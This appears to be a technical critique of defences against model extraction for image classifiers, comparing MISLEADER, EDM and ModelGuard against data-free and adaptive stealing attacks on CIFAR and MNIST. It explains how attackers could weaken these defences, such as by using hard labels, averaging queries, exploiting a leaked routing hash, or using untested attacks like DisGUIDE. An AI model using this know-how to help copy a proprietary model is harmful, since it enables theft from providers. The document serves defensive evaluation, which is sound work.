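Every defence in the table does much worse against DFMS-HL than against DFME on CIFAR-10. The three that alter probabilities have almost no effect on DFMS-HL, because it uses only the top class, which they usually leave unchanged. MISLEADER can change the top class on unusual images, and it lowers the clone's accuracy by 14 to 17 points. But the provider trains the surrogates with a loss that depends on whole probability vectors. A surrogate can satisfy the penalty by moving from 70% to 80% confidence in the same class, a change that an attacker who sees only the top class can't detect.

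DFMS-HL also avoids the step at which DFME is weakest, because it uses the clone's slopes instead of estimating the service's.

The attacker in the CIFAR-100 test probably also had real photographs to guide the generator. Sanyal and colleagues' clone reached 72.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with photographs as a guide but only 43.6% with drawn shapes, and the undefended clone here reached 72.57%. Photographs would explain why the undefended hard-label clone beats the soft-label one by 14 points on this task, even though Wang and colleagues gave their hard-label attacker 10 million queries, a twentieth of the soft-label budget.

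Hard labels don't in themselves help an attacker. When Kariyappa and colleagues ran KnockoffNets on an undefended CIFAR-10 teacher, the clone's accuracy was 12 points lower with hard labels than with soft ones. When Wang and colleagues ran DFME against MeCo, switching to hard labels lowered the ResNet18_8x clone's accuracy from 51.68% to 41.23%. DFMS-HL does well because it was designed for hard labels.

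Anyone who receives soft labels can discard the probabilities and use DFMS-HL, without knowing that the provider has a defence. On CIFAR-10, the best of the three attacks yields a clone with 87.36% accuracy if the teacher is undefended and 71.04% with MISLEADER. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 72.57% and 55.82%. Measured this way, the defence lowers the accuracy of a competent attacker's clone by about 16 or 17 points on either task, rather than the 43 to 47 that the same ResNet18_8x clones lose under DFME.

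That is still better than perturbing the probabilities. Against an attacker who can choose between DFME and DFMS-HL, the three perturbation defences lower the clone's accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and less than one on CIFAR-100. But another defence, DNF, did better in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, holding the hard-label clone on CIFAR-100 to 52.98%. DNF adds extra outputs at several depths of a single network and returns the first sufficiently confident answer. It is trained so that unfamiliar images tend to be answered by an early output. The gap of about three points between the two defences is small, since accuracies in these experiments often vary by two points from run to run, but it means an ensemble has no clear advantage over a single network here.

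### How often clone and teacher agree

Cheng and colleagues report the clones' accuracy, not how often they agree with the teacher. The bounds from the first section limit what the agreement can be. On CIFAR-10 the teacher is wrong on 5.09% of the test images, so a clone's fidelity lies within 5.09 points of its accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the margin is 23.29 points. For the ResNet18_8x clone, this gives the following ranges in per cent:

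| Task | Attack | Fidelity, undefended | Fidelity, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DFME, soft labels | 82–92 | 36–46 |
| CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL, hard labels | 80–90 | 66–76 |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME, soft labels | 35–82 | 0–39 |
| CIFAR-100 | DFMS-HL, hard labels | 49–96 | 33–79 |

On CIFAR-10, the ranges of possible fidelity with and without the defence don't overlap, so fidelity must have fallen along with accuracy. The true values are probably near the middle of these ranges, as they were for Jagielski and colleagues' clones.

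For the hard-label attack on CIFAR-100, the bounds are much less conclusive. It is even possible within them that the clone of the defended service agrees with the teacher more often than the clone of the undefended one does. That would require the clone of the defended service to reproduce a large share of the teacher's mistakes, which seems unlikely when each image has 99 possible wrong answers. Only a direct measurement could rule it out, and this would be easy, since it needs only the two models' answers to the same test images.

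A clone with low fidelity on ordinary photographs can also still help an attacker prepare attacks on the teacher. Papernot and colleagues built their JBDA clones to prepare adversarial examples rather than to classify well. Neither accuracy nor these bounds show how well such examples transfer from a MISLEADER clone to the teacher.

### The ensemble or the penalty

In MISLEADER, the provider replaces the teacher with distilled models, trains them against a simulated clone, gives them different architectures and averages their answers. Any of these changes could account for the results.

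The paper has no run that separates the effect of the ensemble from that of the penalty. Separating them would take four versions of the service, with either one surrogate or three, each trained with the penalty weight $\lambda$ at zero and at its usual value. With $\lambda = 0$ and one surrogate, the service is an ordinary distilled copy of the teacher. Going from one surrogate to three would then show what the ensemble adds, and making $\lambda$ positive would show what the penalty adds. Kariyappa and colleagues did make such a comparison for EDM, and found that an ordinary ensemble, used in place of the diverse one, achieved very little on most tasks.

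Cheng and colleagues' paper doesn't show that three surrogates protect better than the most resistant one would on its own. In its closest experiment, which compared single surrogates but left out the ensemble, clones did best when they matched the surrogate's architecture.

The main results offer some indirect evidence. When the clones are trained on the undefended ResNet34's outputs, the ResNet18_8x clone, from the same family, beats the MobileNetV2 clone by 12 points. With MISLEADER's outputs, the lead shrinks to one point, as one would expect if the ResNet clone had benefited from its resemblance to the teacher and the mixed ensemble had removed that benefit. In that case, the change of architecture might explain roughly 11 of the 47 points that the ResNet clone loses.

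MeCo's results weaken this explanation. MeCo keeps a single ResNet34, so the clone's resemblance to its target doesn't change, yet its lead over MobileNetV2 still shrinks from 12 points to 5. The DenseNet121 clone goes from the weakest of the three without a defence to the strongest, at 61.38%. The architectures seem to react differently to any disturbance of the attack, and three numbers aren't enough to isolate the effect of the mixture.

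The penalty probably provides most of the protection. Stanton and colleagues found larger ensembles slightly easier to match, and EDM's ordinary ensemble gave little protection even though its members hadn't learned from a common teacher. If one penalised surrogate protected as well as three, a provider could drop the other two.

### Borrowed figures for the undefended teacher

For undefended teachers under the data-free attacks, Cheng and colleagues report the same figures as Wang and colleagues to the second decimal, with the same standard deviations over five runs. The teachers' own accuracies also match. Separate training runs don't agree this closely by chance, so Cheng and colleagues almost certainly took the figures from Wang and colleagues' MeCo paper. Each fall therefore compares one team's attack on an undefended teacher with another team's attack on MISLEADER.

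For the data-free attacks this is probably a minor problem. Both papers use the same teacher and clone architectures, and the undefended accuracies on CIFAR-10 are within a point of those in the papers that introduced the attacks. An error of a few points in the baseline wouldn't explain a fall of 47 points, but it would matter more for the 14-point fall under the hard-label attack.

The choice of which version of the clone to score can also introduce error. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports that the clone's accuracy fluctuates during data-free extraction, perhaps because the generator keeps changing the kind of image it makes. A real attacker without images from the task can't tell which version is most accurate, so an experimenter who uses the test set to pick the best one overstates the accuracy such an attacker would get, with or without a defence.

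The KnockoffNets comparison is weaker. Its undefended and EDM figures equal those that Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2021 for attacks on different teachers: a small convolutional network for MNIST and a wide residual network, Wres16-4, for the CIFAR tasks. The clones in that earlier work also had the same architecture as the target, which is the best case for an attacker in Cheng and colleagues' own experiment.

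By these figures, clone accuracy is 11 to 14 points lower under MISLEADER than under EDM on all three tasks. Differences in experimental set-up alone can produce a gap that large. When attackers queried undefended CIFAR-10 teachers with CIFAR-100 images, clone accuracy ranged from 79.55% in Guo and colleagues' tests to 93.5% in Truong and colleagues', a span as large as the gap between EDM and MISLEADER on that task. MISLEADER's 30-point reduction from the undefended figure is about twice that span, so some of it is probably due to the defence. Showing that MISLEADER beats EDM would require a test in which one team attacks both.

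The MNIST result also depends on a weak attack. The undefended figure comes from an attacker who queried with pictures of clothes, and EDM's protection almost vanished when Guo and colleagues used handwritten letters instead. MISLEADER says its defence doesn't rely on queries being unusual, so it should hold up better against letters. Repeating the attack with letters would be a simple test of that claim.

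An even more direct test would give the attacker unlabelled images from the teacher's own task, as Jagielski and colleagues did in an attack that needed only 250 queries. None of the three attacks in the table does this. The results therefore show that MISLEADER works to varying degrees against out-of-distribution queries, which EDM already covered, but they don't test its main theoretical advantage.

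Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments. Cheng and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in June 2025, and there seems to be no peer-reviewed version or later revision that fills the gaps. EDM and MeCo were both peer-reviewed at major conferences, and Guo and colleagues got considerably different results when they re-tested EDM, especially on MNIST.

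## What an attacker who knows of the ensemble can do

Cheng and colleagues tested MISLEADER against DFME, DFMS-HL and KnockoffNets, which all predate it, and didn't adapt these attacks to the defence. Their attackers in effect assumed that a single ordinary model was answering. A provider can't count on real attackers assuming this, because the designs and code of EDM and MISLEADER are public, and an attacker who ends up with a poor clone has good reason to find out why. A defence therefore has to hold up against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

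### Reversing altered answers

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker a lot when the defence alters the model's output probabilities. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the provider alters its answers. The attacker tries to recover the original answers, then trains the clone on the result.

One such attack is D-DAE, by Chen and colleagues. The attacker trains small models, alters their answers the way the provider would, and trains another network to undo the alteration. Tang and colleagues add an attack of their own, Partial Bayes, which uses a table of possible original answers and their altered versions. For each altered answer $\hat y$ from the service, the attacker takes the average of the originals $y$ that would have led to it:

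$$r^*(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y \mid \hat y\,]$$

This guess minimises the expected squared error. The table gives clone accuracy in per cent for a teacher that recognises 256 kinds of object and an attacker who queried it with 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. MAD is the defence called P-poison in the comparison with MISLEADER, and the two versions of ModelGuard are the researchers' own defences.

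| Defence | No recovery | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00 | 83.00 | 83.00 |
| MAD | 66.20 | 80.16 | 82.80 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.22 | 77.38 | 82.78 |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02 | 50.97 | 80.83 |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72 | 74.28 | 75.17 |

ModelGuard-W looks like the best defence by 10 points when the attacker does not attempt recovery, but it offers little protection against Partial Bayes. ModelGuard-S, which looks much weaker without recovery, is the best of the four against Partial Bayes.

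However, the Partial Bayes figures probably overstate the attack. A complete table would be far too large, so the researchers filled theirs with answers close to the true originals, which a real attacker doesn't know. D-DAE works without that knowledge and still removes 83% of MAD's protection, but against ModelGuard-W it makes the clone worse.

ModelGuard-S holds up because it returns the same representative answer for a whole group of similar originals. Suppose an answer of 0.70 could stand for anything between 0.60 and 0.80, with all values equally likely. The attacker can do no better than guess 0.70, which is typically off by about 0.058. Tang and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If the attacker has to recover $m$ independent values $Y$ from the altered answers $\hat Y$, any recovery method $r$ satisfies

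$$\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\hat Y) - Y \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2h/m}$$

Here $h$ is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the attacker remains about the original answers after seeing the altered ones. In the example, the formula gives a typical error of at least 0.048. If the attacker can recover the originals exactly from the altered answers, this minimum drops to zero.

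### Why an ensemble is harder to reverse

D-DAE and Partial Bayes need a fixed rule that turns each original answer into an altered one, and an ensemble has no such rule. Suppose MISLEADER's teacher would answer (0.9, 0.1) for two different pictures. The surrogates' average depends on the picture and not only on the teacher's answer, so it might be (0.8, 0.2) for one picture and (0.3, 0.7) for the other. A table of answers can't undo that. EDM has no teacher, so there are no original answers to recover.

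These attacks therefore don't carry over in their present form. An attacker could still train a similar teacher and surrogates and study how the surrogates' answers usually differ from the teacher's. If MISLEADER's surrogates are systematically overconfident, for example, the attacker might be able to correct for it. Random differences from the provider's own training runs would be much harder to correct for.

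The attacker may not need to recover the teacher's answers, since a faithful copy of an accurate service would be nearly as valuable as a copy of the teacher.

The reversal in the ranking still matters for ensembles. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, MISLEADER did well against attackers who ignored how it works. ModelGuard-W also did best against such attackers.

### Averaging EDM's answers

Kariyappa and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on their own defence. The attacker tries to obtain the average of the five members' answers, which has none of the jumps that make the service hard to copy. Because the hash always sends the same image to the same member, the attacker sends five altered versions of each image, averages the answers, and trains the clone on the original image with this average. The attacker makes large changes to position, shape, brightness and colour so that some versions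 are more likely to reach other members.

The attack needs 250,000 queries instead of 50,000, which raises its cost from $5 to $25 at the Amazon price used earlier. The table gives clone accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the accuracy that the clone regains as a fraction of the accuracy it lost to EDM.

| Task | Undefended | EDM, ordinary attack | EDM, averaging attack | Protection removed |
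|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.18 | 51.34 | 72.00 | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 34.76 | 15.28 | 15.02 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39 | 68.50 | 63.89 | none |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04 | 41.16 | 50.98 | 83% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.85 | 30.15 | 54.78 | 62% |

As the designers point out, the clones still fall short of those trained on a single model, but on CIFAR-100 the gap is only two points. Averaging removes more than half of the protection on three of the five tasks, so the paper's main text is too generous in calling EDM effective against adaptive attacks.

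On CIFAR-100 and the flower dataset, averaging cancels the diversity loss's entire benefit. Clones of the ordinary ensemble, whose members were not trained to disagree, reached 50.44% and 54.78% respectively. The flower figure is identical to the one with averaging, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. A coincidence is quite possible, since the flower percentages all fit a test set of only 272 images.

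On CIFAR-10 the averaging attack produces a worse clone than the ordinary attack, and the paper doesn't explain why. The designers give two general reasons why averaging falls short: a member may answer an altered image differently from the original, and the hash sends most altered versions to the same member. But both reasons should also apply to CIFAR-100, where averaging works very well. The paper gives no margins of error, so part of the difference may be chance.

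A sensible attacker would use averaging only where it helps. EDM's protection against Kariyappa and colleagues' best soft-label attack then falls from 40 points to 15 on the flowers task and from 12 to 2 on CIFAR-100. It stays the same on the other three tasks, because averaging doesn't help on CIFAR-10 and JBDA still produces the best clones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### More queries or more members' answers

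The extra queries alone don't seem to explain the averaging attacker's gain. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the clone's accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 3.4 for doubling the query budget without averaging and 2.3 for using a larger clone. The attacker ran out of new images in the doubled-budget test but can always make more altered copies, so the averaging test is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do.

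Tang and colleagues ran almost the same procedure on undefended models, under the name Smoothing Attack. With soft labels, it left the clone's accuracy unchanged on CIFAR-100, raised it by half a point on CIFAR-10 and lowered it on two other tasks. Averaging over altered images therefore does little by itself to improve a clone. Its success against EDM probably comes from combining different members' answers.

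Kariyappa and colleagues tested the larger clone, the bigger budget and the averaging separately. Combining them could make a stronger attack than any one of them alone, because a large clone needs more data to fit a complicated function.

Their tests of averaging also used only soft labels. Averaging might still work against hard labels, because averaging several of them gives vote shares, which contain some of the information in a soft label. When Tang and colleagues' undefended models returned only the top class, smoothing raised the clone's accuracy by 3 to 6 points on all four tasks.

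### What the secret hash protects

The secret hash makes averaging less efficient. If each altered version were equally likely to reach any of the five members, five versions would on average reach 3.4 different members, and it would take 11.4 to reach them all. If 60% of the versions stayed with the original member and the rest were spread evenly over the others, five versions would reach only 2.6 members on average. The original member would also supply 60% of the answers, so the result would be far from an equal average.

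This also means that five versions per image is a modest test. More versions would reach the other members more often, but the reported results cover only five. Stronger alterations are less promising, because an image altered too much no longer resembles the original, and the answers no longer concern the same thing.

An attacker who could calculate the hash would know in advance which images go to a particular member and could train a clone on those alone. The clone would then learn from an ordinary continuous model. The attacker would need about five times as many images to choose from, but no extra queries.

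Kariyappa and colleagues note that averaging would still take many queries if the hash became known, because the number needed grows with the number of members. An attacker who singles out one member avoids these extra queries, so EDM probably loses most of its protection if the hash leaks. The clone of one member might still be worse than the clone of an ordinary model, because the diversity loss can make a member's answers to unfamiliar images unusual. The paper doesn't test this.

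The designers suggest that a provider train the hash network on a private dataset to make the secret harder to guess. They also expect that the provider could detect an attacker who sends many altered versions of the same images. But Tang and colleagues point out that attackers can divide their queries among several accounts and pool the answers, which would make the pattern harder to detect.

### A soft vote has nothing left to average

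Neither strategy makes sense against MISLEADER. Every answer already combines all three surrogates, so the attacker can't single one out, and there is no noise to average away. The soft vote gives every customer the kind of average that an attacker on EDM can only approximate by paying five times as much.

EDM's adaptive test is therefore a reason to doubt soft voting. On three of five tasks, clones did much better when the attacker approximated the members' average than when the clones learned from single members' answers. The comparison is loose, because MISLEADER's surrogates train against simulated clones and EDM's members don't. But any protection soft voting gives the teacher has to come from the surrogates' training, because the averaging itself hides very little.

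A provider that retrains the surrogates from time to time could also introduce variation by accident, because an attacker could then collect two different answers to the same image. Tang and colleagues studied a version of their defence in which answers could change between queries. Averaging the first and second answers reduced the attacker's error on the changed answers by 31 to 46%. Fewer than 5% of the answers changed, too few to make much difference to the clone, but replacing all three surrogates could change many more.

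Cheng and colleagues report only one change to an attack, which was to raise DFME's budget on MNIST from 2 million queries to 20 million. The clone's accuracy rose only from 11.81% to 14.09%, so more queries don't make this attack work. DFME probably fails because it can't estimate how the service's answers change from picture to picture. If so, an attacker would do better to use a method that doesn't need that estimate.

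### A data-free attack with two clones

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method. The attacker trains two clones on the same answers from the service, starting from different random weights, and trains a generator to make pictures on which the clones disagree. When they disagree, at least one of them differs from the service and can learn from the service's answer. The attacker can measure the disagreement without querying the service, so every query goes into training the clones.

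With 20 million queries and soft labels, the pair of clones reached 94.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.10% for DFME and 95.54% for the undefended teacher. The pair matched DFME's accuracy after about 3.1 million queries. On CIFAR-100 it reached 69.47% with 10 million queries, while the DFME clone in Wang and colleagues' tests reached 58.72% with 200 million. These figures come from averaging the two clones' answers, so the attacker also uses a soft vote.

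DisGUIDE also works with hard labels. On CIFAR-10, its clones reached 87.93% accuracy with 8 million queries, about 3 points more than DFMS-HL. On CIFAR-100, they reached 62.04%, compared with 43.56% for DFMS-HL guided by drawn shapes and 72.8% for DFMS-HL guided by photographs.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested DisGUIDE only on undefended models, and Cheng and colleagues didn't include it in their tests of MISLEADER. The reasoning behind DisGUIDE applies to any service that gives consistent answers, including a soft vote. MISLEADER reduced clone accuracy most against DFME. The reductions would probably be smaller against DisGUIDE, as they were against DFMS-HL, which also doesn't estimate the service's slopes. EDM might do better than MISLEADER against DisGUIDE, because two clones would tend to disagree near EDM's jumps, and the generator might use many queries on pictures that teach the clones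 little about the task. Both predictions are guesses until someone runs DisGUIDE against these defences.

Attackers also have a newer option than DisGUIDE. In *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) criticise existing data-free attacks as too complex and present their own. Cheng and colleagues didn't test MISLEADER against that attack either.

### Other clones and groups of clones

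Cheng and colleagues used the same three architectures for the CIFAR clones as for the surrogates. A real attacker could choose from many more, and the choice can matter a great deal.

In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues trained five clones with different architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet classification, to copy an undefended ResNet-34 that returned only hard labels. The attacker could make 30,000 queries and used most of them on images where the clones' predictions disagreed. In one version of the attack, the clones also trained on unlabelled images for which they all confidently predicted the same label, which required no further queries.

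On CIFAR-10, the group's majority vote reached 83.06% accuracy, compared with 80.47% for the best earlier method in the comparison. But one member, an EfficientNet-B2, reached 87.61% by itself, while the clone with the same architecture as the teacher reached only 74.21%. In this test, using a more capable clone helped more than matching the teacher's architecture. The individual figures are each clone's best result from any round, so they somewhat overstate accuracy, but the 13-point gap is too large to ignore.

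That limits what Cheng and colleagues' experiment with matching architectures can show, because it covered only three architectures. If a stronger network can copy a different type of model well, MISLEADER's mixture of architectures may be less of an obstacle than it seems.

A group of clones might also help an attacker copy MISLEADER more closely. If the attacker trained one clone for each of the three architectures and averaged their answers, the copy would have the same structure as the service. It could then in principle match the service exactly, which a single small clone may be unable to do. Training might not find that exact match, because students match their teachers poorly even when an exact solution exists. Jindal and colleagues also mention DivTheft, a divide-and-conquer attack designed to copy ensembles. Cheng and colleagues didn't test it.

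The mixture may still help against an attacker who wants to prepare adversarial examples. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, 97.64% of the examples made with a clone that shared the teacher's architecture also fooled the teacher, but only 54.81% of those made with the more accurate EfficientNet clone did. MISLEADER has no single architecture to match, so such examples might transfer less well to it. Cheng and colleagues measured only the clones' accuracy, so their results don't show whether this is true.

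MISLEADER leaves attackers and defenders who adapt to each other to future work. Its training does include a simulated attacker that adapts, but the provider chooses that attacker's architecture and images, and a real attacker may use different ones.

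## What honest users and the provider pay

Honest users lose little accuracy with either ensemble on standard test images. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each service and of the single model it replaces. A dash marks a task that Cheng and colleagues didn't test.

| Task | Single model | EDM | Teacher | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.49 | 99.50 | 98.91 | 98.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.02 | 91.01 | – | – |
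| CIFAR-10 | 94.83 | 94.35 | 94.91 | 95.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.87 | 74.83 | 76.71 | 78.15 |
| Flowers-17 | 95.15 | 95.22 | – | – |

EDM's largest accuracy drop is 0.48 points on CIFAR-10, or 48 of the 10,000 test images. Kariyappa and colleagues set a limit of half a point, but they also report that accuracy hardly fell when they gave the diversity loss a large weight. This is plausible because the ensemble's members learn to agree on one set of images and disagree on another.

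MISLEADER is more accurate than its teacher on all three tasks. Most of the other defences in Cheng and colleagues' comparison lost between 0.3 and 1.5 points on the CIFAR tasks, but DNF, the single network with early outputs, reached 78.73% on CIFAR-100, more than MISLEADER. The gains are small relative to the noise. On CIFAR-100, MISLEADER leads the teacher by 1.44 points, and the teacher's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.25 points. The teacher's figures also match those in Wang and colleagues' paper, so they may come from a different network than the one the surrogates learned from.

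### Why an average can beat its teacher

Averaging helps when models make different mistakes. The formula for a randomly drawn member also shows by how much, if the true answer $y$ takes the place of the clone's answer:

$$(y-\bar f)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y-f_i)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of a soft vote, which averages the members' predictions, equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. If three surrogates give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their squared errors average 0.22 and the variance is 0.06, so the soft vote's squared error is 0.16. Accuracy usually rises as squared error falls, though the formula doesn't guarantee it.

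If three models each misclassified 5% of images, and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be wrong on only 0.7%. MISLEADER misclassifies 4.54% of the CIFAR-10 test images and its teacher 5.09%, so the surrogates must share most of their mistakes, as one might expect of models with a common teacher.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to having several distilled models as teachers, which they say provides richer training signals. But in their algorithm each surrogate has only one teacher, and the surrogates are combined only when answering queries. Averaging their outputs is a simpler explanation. The true labels may also help by allowing a surrogate to correct its teacher. The paper doesn't give the surrogates' individual accuracies, so each may be less accurate than the teacher even though their average is more accurate.

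The penalty also has a small weight, $\lambda$. Cheng and colleagues tried values between 0.001 and 0.1, at most a tenth of the weight on the distillation loss.

Comparing MISLEADER with a single teacher understates the accuracy that honest users lose, because a provider willing to run three models could average three undefended ones. In Stanton and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, this raised accuracy from 74.8% to 76.4%. The loss is the difference between MISLEADER's accuracy and that of such an ensemble, which Cheng and colleagues didn't test. EDM's users give up a similar gain. Their provider trains five models but gives each customer the answer of only one.

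### Answers that change

Two services can be equally accurate and still give different answers. By the bounds in the first section, MISLEADER's top answer differs from its teacher's on between 0.55% and 9.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and between 1.4% and 45% of the CIFAR-100 test images. The true shares are probably well below the upper limits. Neither paper reports a direct count, which would need only the two sets of answers.

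Changes in the service's answers matter to customers who have built something around the old ones, such as a rule that sends certain categories to a human reviewer. Even a more accurate service can break such a rule. Stanton and colleagues' ImageNet student, for example, was more accurate than its teacher but disagreed with it on many images.

### Computation and storage

For each query, EDM runs one member of its ensemble and a small hash network, which adds about 2.5% overhead on CIFAR-10. MISLEADER runs all its surrogates for every query. They can run in parallel, so the customer waits only for the slowest, but the provider pays to run all of them.

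The table compares services with three members. It assumes that the teacher needs 100 units of work per query and 100 units of storage, and that a smaller model needs proportionally less of both. It leaves out storage for the hash network and for the teacher, which the provider would keep in case it needs new surrogates.

| Service | Work per query | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 100 | 100 |
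| Routing, members as large as the teacher | 102.5 | 300 |
| Soft vote, surrogates as large as the teacher | 300 | 300 |
| Soft vote, surrogates a third of the size | 100 | 100 |
| Soft vote, surrogates a quarter of the size | 75 | 75 |
| Routing, members a quarter of the size | 27.5 | 75 |

A soft vote therefore takes no more compute to run than the teacher if the surrogates together are no larger than the teacher. Cheng and colleagues give no operation counts, but one of their surrogates has about half as many layers as the teacher and another is a network designed for phones, so their vote probably takes well under three times the teacher's compute. Whether much smaller surrogates would still be accurate enough for customers will depend on the task.

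Kariyappa and colleagues point out that a data centre can avoid EDM's extra storage. If several machines already run copies of the same model, the provider can put a different member on each and send each query to the machine with the member the hash selects. This works best if the hash spreads queries evenly, since a member that receives more queries needs more machines. The provider also needs spare copies, because otherwise a fixed share of images would get no answer when a machine breaks.

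### Training

Kariyappa and colleagues estimate that training an EDM ensemble of $N$ models takes $N$ times as much compute as training a single model. This may be too low, because each member processes a batch of unfamiliar images as well as a batch of labelled ones. With batches of equal size, three members would need about six times as much compute as one ordinary model, rather than three.

MISLEADER's training costs more, because every surrogate has its own simulated clone. A common rule of thumb is that updating a model on an image takes three times as much work as getting an answer from it. Ordinary training of a teacher-sized model then costs 300 units per image. For a surrogate of that size, with one clone update per batch, the cost per pair of original and altered images is:

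- 300 units to update the clone on the altered image
- 600 units to update the surrogate on both images
- 100 units for the teacher's answer to the original image
- 100 units for the updated clone's answer to the altered image

That makes 1,100 units for one surrogate and 3,300 for three, or eleven times the compute of ordinary training over the same number of passes. With surrogates a quarter of the teacher's size, the total is 1,050 units, or three and a half times. If the clone gets five updates per batch instead of one, full-size surrogates take 23 times as much compute as ordinary training. The paper doesn't give the number of updates per batch, but it lists lower training overhead as a goal for future work.

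The provider also has to choose the temperature, the weight on the teacher's answers and the weight on the penalty. Each combination needs a new training run, and the provider can only measure how well it protects by attacking the trained ensemble, which with DFME takes another 20 million queries on CIFAR-10. The provider does this tuning only once, though, and for a busy service the work per query will matter more.

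### Honest users with unusual images

The remaining drawbacks don't show up in average accuracy, and neither paper measured them. The most obvious one arises because EDM trains its members to disagree on unfamiliar images, which honest customers may also send, perhaps because of an unusual camera or bad weather. The hash then picks one of several conflicting answers for reasons unrelated to the image's content.

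A single model also makes mistakes on such images, but EDM can make the mistakes worse and harder to notice. Suppose a ten-class service with five members receives such an image, and no two members give any probability to the same class. The members then give probability to at most two classes each on average, so their top probabilities average at least 50%. At most one member can predict the right class, so if each member is equally likely to answer, the service is right at most 20% of the time while its reported confidence averages at least 50%.

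The provider could detect these cases by running all the members and comparing their answers, but would then lose EDM's low running cost. A soft vote gives customers some warning automatically, because averaging conflicting answers produces low confidence.

MISLEADER may have a related problem with cropped and grey photographs, because its objective does not keep the surrogates close to the teacher on them. Testing the service on altered versions of the test images would show whether customers get less accurate predictions for such photographs, but the published accuracies are for the unaltered images.

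### Less reliable probabilities

Many customers use the probabilities as well as the top answer, for instance to decide which cases a person should check. They need those probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Neither paper reports calibration.

Single classifiers are often already poorly calibrated. *ADS-C* describes its teachers as severely overconfident. The CIFAR-10 teacher classifies 92.70% of the test images correctly, yet its median top probability is above 99.999%.

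Averaging, by contrast, tends to lower confidence, because the average's top probability can't exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. If one surrogate answers (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.2, 0.8), their top probabilities average 0.85, but the soft vote is (0.55, 0.45). This improves calibration if the surrogates are overconfident, but makes the ensemble underconfident if they are already well calibrated. MISLEADER's penalty may counteract this by making the surrogates more confident, and it is hard to guess which effect is larger.

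### Rare classes and groups of users

Accuracy can fall sharply on a small group of queries with little effect on the average. If a class makes up 1% of the queries and its accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. If accuracy on the other classes also rose by half a point, overall accuracy would go up despite the loss.

There is some reason to expect such losses from distillation. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) examines teachers trained on many examples of some classes and few of others. Rebalancing the distillation loss to correct for this raised one student's accuracy on rare classes from 38.30% to 40.51%. With both of the paper's corrections, a MobileNetV2 student, the same type of network as one of MISLEADER's surrogates, gained 9.28 points on rare classes and 4.34 overall. Ordinary distillation had evidently passed on some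 of the teacher's bias towards common classes. MISLEADER uses an ordinary distillation loss, but the CIFAR datasets have equal numbers of images in every class, so tests on them can't show this problem.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examines a different kind of bias, in which a model relies on misleading cues in its training data. It reports that smaller students generally do worse than their teachers on both familiar and unfamiliar test data, and that a student may amplify bias that remains in its teacher. Adding an anti-bias term to the distillation loss isn't a simple remedy, because the two goals can interfere with each other in training. In MISLEADER, such a term would also compete with the penalty.

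The evidence from speech recognition is more encouraging on gaps between demographic groups. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compares versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with smaller models distilled from them. The relative gap between groups narrowed in 21 of 27 comparisons, widened in 4 and barely changed in 2. But the overall error rate rose in all 27, by between 0.07% and 31.4% of its original value. The relative gap can narrow even when every group is worse off. For example, if one group's error rate rises from 10% to 12% and another's from 20% to 22%, the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.83.

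These results are for single student models. Averaging three surrogates may reduce their biases or preserve them, so a provider would have to check its own service group by group.

### Customers who may copy

Some customers have permission to distil. For example, a company might pay for the right to train a small model that runs on its own devices. The service can't tell this customer from a thief, so it gives both the same training material. Discarding the probabilities doesn't necessarily help, since clones of MISLEADER also lost 8 to 18 points when trained on hard labels.

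However, a customer with permission probably has real images of the right kind, while the attackers in those tests used generated ones. The customer's loss may therefore be smaller, but an attacker with similar images would then also get a better clone. The provider could instead give selected customers access to the teacher under a contract. This would spare them the loss, but anyone who got hold of their access could copy the teacher directly.

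### Is the protection worth the price?

*ADS-C* proposes a minimum standard for any defence. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the clone's accuracy without and with the defence, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ the accuracy that honest users get. The exchange rate is

$$r = \frac{c_0 - c_1}{s_0 - s_1}$$

If $r$ is 1, the clone loses one point for every point that honest users lose. The provider could do as well by serving a worse model, so a useful defence needs an $r$ much higher than 1.

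EDM easily passes on CIFAR-10 against KnockoffNets with soft labels. The clone loses 16.9 points of accuracy and honest users lose 0.48, a ratio of about 35. On CIFAR-100 the ratio is almost 300, but that figure means little because honest users' loss amounts to only four test images in 10,000. MISLEADER has no meaningful ratio because its measured accuracy goes up, but it requires extra computation and has the hidden drawbacks.

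A high rate doesn't guarantee useful protection. When the attacker uses JBDA on Fashion-MNIST, EDM lowers the clone's accuracy by 0.94 points and the service's by 0.01, a rate of 94. The clone still gets 72% of the test images right.

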